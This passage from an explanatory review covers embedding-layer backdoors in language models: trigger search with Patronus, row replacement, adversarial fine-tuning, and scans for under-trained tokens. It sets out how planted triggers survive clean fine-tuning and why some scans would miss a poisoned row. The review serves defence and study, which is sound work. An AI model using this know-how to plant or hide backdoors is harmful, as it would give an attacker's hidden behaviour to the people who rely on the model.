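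What the defender puts in place of the flagged rows turns out to be crucial. Jiang and colleagues compared several replacements for the sentence trigger:

| Change to the flagged rows | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Restore the original pretrained rows | 99.9% |
| Add random noise | 13.8% |
| Replace the whole row with padding | 4.9% |
| Replace only the most changed coordinates with padding | 5.5% |

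Restoring the original rows failed almost completely, as it had in the experiments with fine-pruning. The padding values worked because they prevented the network from recognising the trigger. This is like deleting the trigger from every input, and the layers that learned to respond to it with the attacker's label may well remain intact.

Making tokens unreadable can harm a model in ways that these tests would miss. The structural trigger relied partly on words such as "when" and "if". A model can often judge the sentiment of a review without these words, but it may not be able to follow a conditional instruction. The tests covered sentiment, offensive language and news topics, where single conjunctions matter little.

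They also tried removing the most changed parameters from each of BERT's first five layers. For the single-word backdoor, this reduced accuracy to between 50% and 68%, and the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 91%. They concluded that changes outside the embedding layer were not strongly linked to the backdoor. But zeroing many weights badly damaged the classifier, so the test provides little evidence of where the backdoor was stored.

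The method requires the poisoned data, so it is limited to people who train a model themselves on data they don't trust. Someone who downloads poisoned weights usually doesn't have the attacker's data. If that person trains the embeddings on clean text, the trigger's row gets no gradient, so the method won't flag it.

### Searching a pretrained model for triggers

An attacker can poison a pretrained model before anyone has chosen a task for it. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which a trigger makes the model produce a fixed internal vector regardless of the surrounding text. A victim then adds an output layer and fine-tunes the model. The output layer assigns some label to the fixed vector, so every triggered input tends to get that label. The attacker can't know the label in advance, so they plant several triggers with different vectors.

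These backdoors survived clean fine-tuning. In BERT, one version still had a success rate of 99.6% after three epochs on about 60,000 film-review sentences, while the same triggers had a success rate of 8.0% on a clean model. The attacker had trained the whole network, so the result doesn't show how much the triggers' unchanged embedding rows contributed.

*Patronus* looks for triggers by their effect on the internal vector, so it needs neither task labels nor the attacker's data. It starts with several randomly chosen candidates and inserts each into clean sentences. A loss function then rewards candidates that move the vectors far from their clean positions and bring different sentences close together. To improve a candidate $t$, the defender calculates the gradient of this loss with respect to its embedding $e_t$ and chooses the token $w$ that minimises

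$$(e_w-e_t)^{\top}\nabla_{e_t}\mathcal L.$$

This is a first-order estimate of how the loss would change if $w$ replaced $t$, so one gradient calculation is enough to rank the entire vocabulary. The estimate can be poor when the embeddings of $w$ and $t$ are far apart.

In a second test, a candidate counts as a trigger if the cosine similarity between triggered and clean versions of a sentence is below 0.4 and the similarity between different triggered sentences is above 0.9. These values were 0.08 and 0.99 in one backdoored BERT, compared with 0.97 and 0.65 in a clean BERT.

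Zhao and colleagues found at least one trigger in all but one of 436 backdoored models. They flagged none of 15 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 18%. After five rounds of searching, they had recovered 99% to 100% of all single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of all triggers that were whole words split into several tokens.

For single-token triggers, the search may not be much faster than testing the whole vocabulary. The most thorough version of the search took about an hour per model for two of the three attacks, and a faster version took about nine minutes but found fewer triggers. The defender could apply the same similarity test to all 30,000 tokens in roughly the time estimated earlier for a classifier.

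For multi-token triggers, the search uses a dictionary of 7,000 words, each split into up to six tokens. A word such as "pulchritude" is then one candidate instead of a combination of four tokens. A defender could also test every word in the dictionary, since running all 7,000 on 100 sentences would take only 700,000 runs. Neither the search nor the full test covers a trigger that combines two arbitrary words.

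Only 53% of the suspicious tokens found were triggers the attacker had planted. The others were unintended triggers that also moved the model's vectors to unusual positions, apparently as a side effect of training several backdoors at once. They are useful to a defender because they also reveal abnormal behaviour.

Once the triggers are known, the defender can filter them out of inputs or train the model to ignore them. Zhao and colleagues tested two forms of training. In adversarial fine-tuning, the victim's data include extra copies of the examples with the triggers inserted and the correct labels kept. In adversarial pretraining, the defender trains the model to give triggered and clean sentences the same internal vector before it learns a task. The success rates for one attack on SST-2 were:

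| Treatment | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary clean fine-tuning | 99.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 59.9% |
| Backdoor Token Unlearning | 83.0% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 10.2% |
| Adversarial pretraining | 9.0% |
| Clean model | 8.0% |

The researchers tested an adapted version of *Backdoor Token Unlearning* that compares embeddings from before and after the poisoning, not the original three-round procedure. Still, the 83.0% suggests that the changed embedding rows are a poor guide to this attack.

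Comparing ordinary with adversarial fine-tuning comes close to isolating the effect of the missing gradient. Both used the same task, and the main difference was that adversarial fine-tuning included the trigger with correct labels. The backdoor's success rate differed by 89 points. Clean data apparently failed to remove the backdoor because they contained no examples of the behaviour to correct. This doesn't show that the embedding row was responsible, since triggered examples also produce gradients in every later layer that the trigger affects.

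After adversarial fine-tuning, triggered sentences still formed separate clusters inside the network, but the network now labeled them correctly. After adversarial pretraining, triggered and clean sentences overlapped. Later training may therefore undo the repair from adversarial fine-tuning more easily, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

They also tried the method on GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model used as a classifier, and adversarial fine-tuning reduced one attack's success rate from 95.3% to 8.5%. This result doesn't extend directly to free-text generation, where an attacker can train the model to take an action that no classification label describes.

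### Unusual rows in released models

Without a trusted original, a defender might look for unusual embedding rows, but ordinary training also produces many of them. Land and Bartolo, who weren't looking for backdoors, found under-trained tokens in every released model they tested.

In untied models, they ranked tokens by the length of their input rows. In tied models, they ranked each row $e_i$ by its cosine distance from $u$, the average row of some tokens known to be unused:

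$$1-\frac{e_i\cdot u}{\|e_i\|\,\|u\|}.$$

A token with a small distance is probably under-trained. The analysis excluded tokens that ordinary text can't produce and byte fragments that can't be written as text on their own.

Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens, those with the lowest scores, by prompting the model to repeat each one. The prompts make an ordinary token very likely, and a token was confirmed only if its output probability stayed below 1% in all of them. In the OLMo model, testing every eligible token confirmed 191 tokens, and testing only this 2% confirmed 175 of them.

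The numbers varied widely between models:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
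| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the counts don't describe current ones. But the causes are likely to recur. Developers often build the tokeniser from different data than they train the model on. GPT-2's vocabulary includes a token from the username "SolidGoldMagikarp", and that token was under-trained in GPT-J, which reused the vocabulary. In StarCoder2, a single document with repeated placeholder text produced several long tokens that hardly appeared again in training.

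Under-trained tokens can make a model produce nonsense or fail to repeat a simple string, so a strange embedding and strange behaviour can both occur without an attacker. Suppose that one model in 1,000 had a single poisoned row and that the average model had 300 under-trained tokens. Across 1,000 models, a scan that flagged every unusual row would find one poisoned row among about 300,000 harmless ones.

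The length of an embedding row is hard to interpret without knowing how weight decay was applied in training. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay applied only to weights used in the current batch, so the rows of absent tokens didn't shrink towards zero. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay. A defender who doesn't know these settings can't assume that a long row for a rare token is suspicious.

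A poisoned row may also look better trained than its token's frequency would suggest, because the attacker gives a rare token a strong and specific effect. Land and Bartolo's ranking puts the least trained tokens first, so it could place such a row far down the list. Their prompts also test whether a model can repeat a token, not whether adding the token to another prompt changes the model's answer. The survey therefore cannot show whether any of these models has an embedding backdoor.

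The three repair studies used backdoored models built for the experiments, so they don't show how common such backdoors are in public models. A better way to check an individual model would be to find rare tokens whose embedding rows have changed more than their frequency explains, then insert those tokens into ordinary text. If a token makes the model give the same answer to unrelated inputs, that is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than an unusual row.
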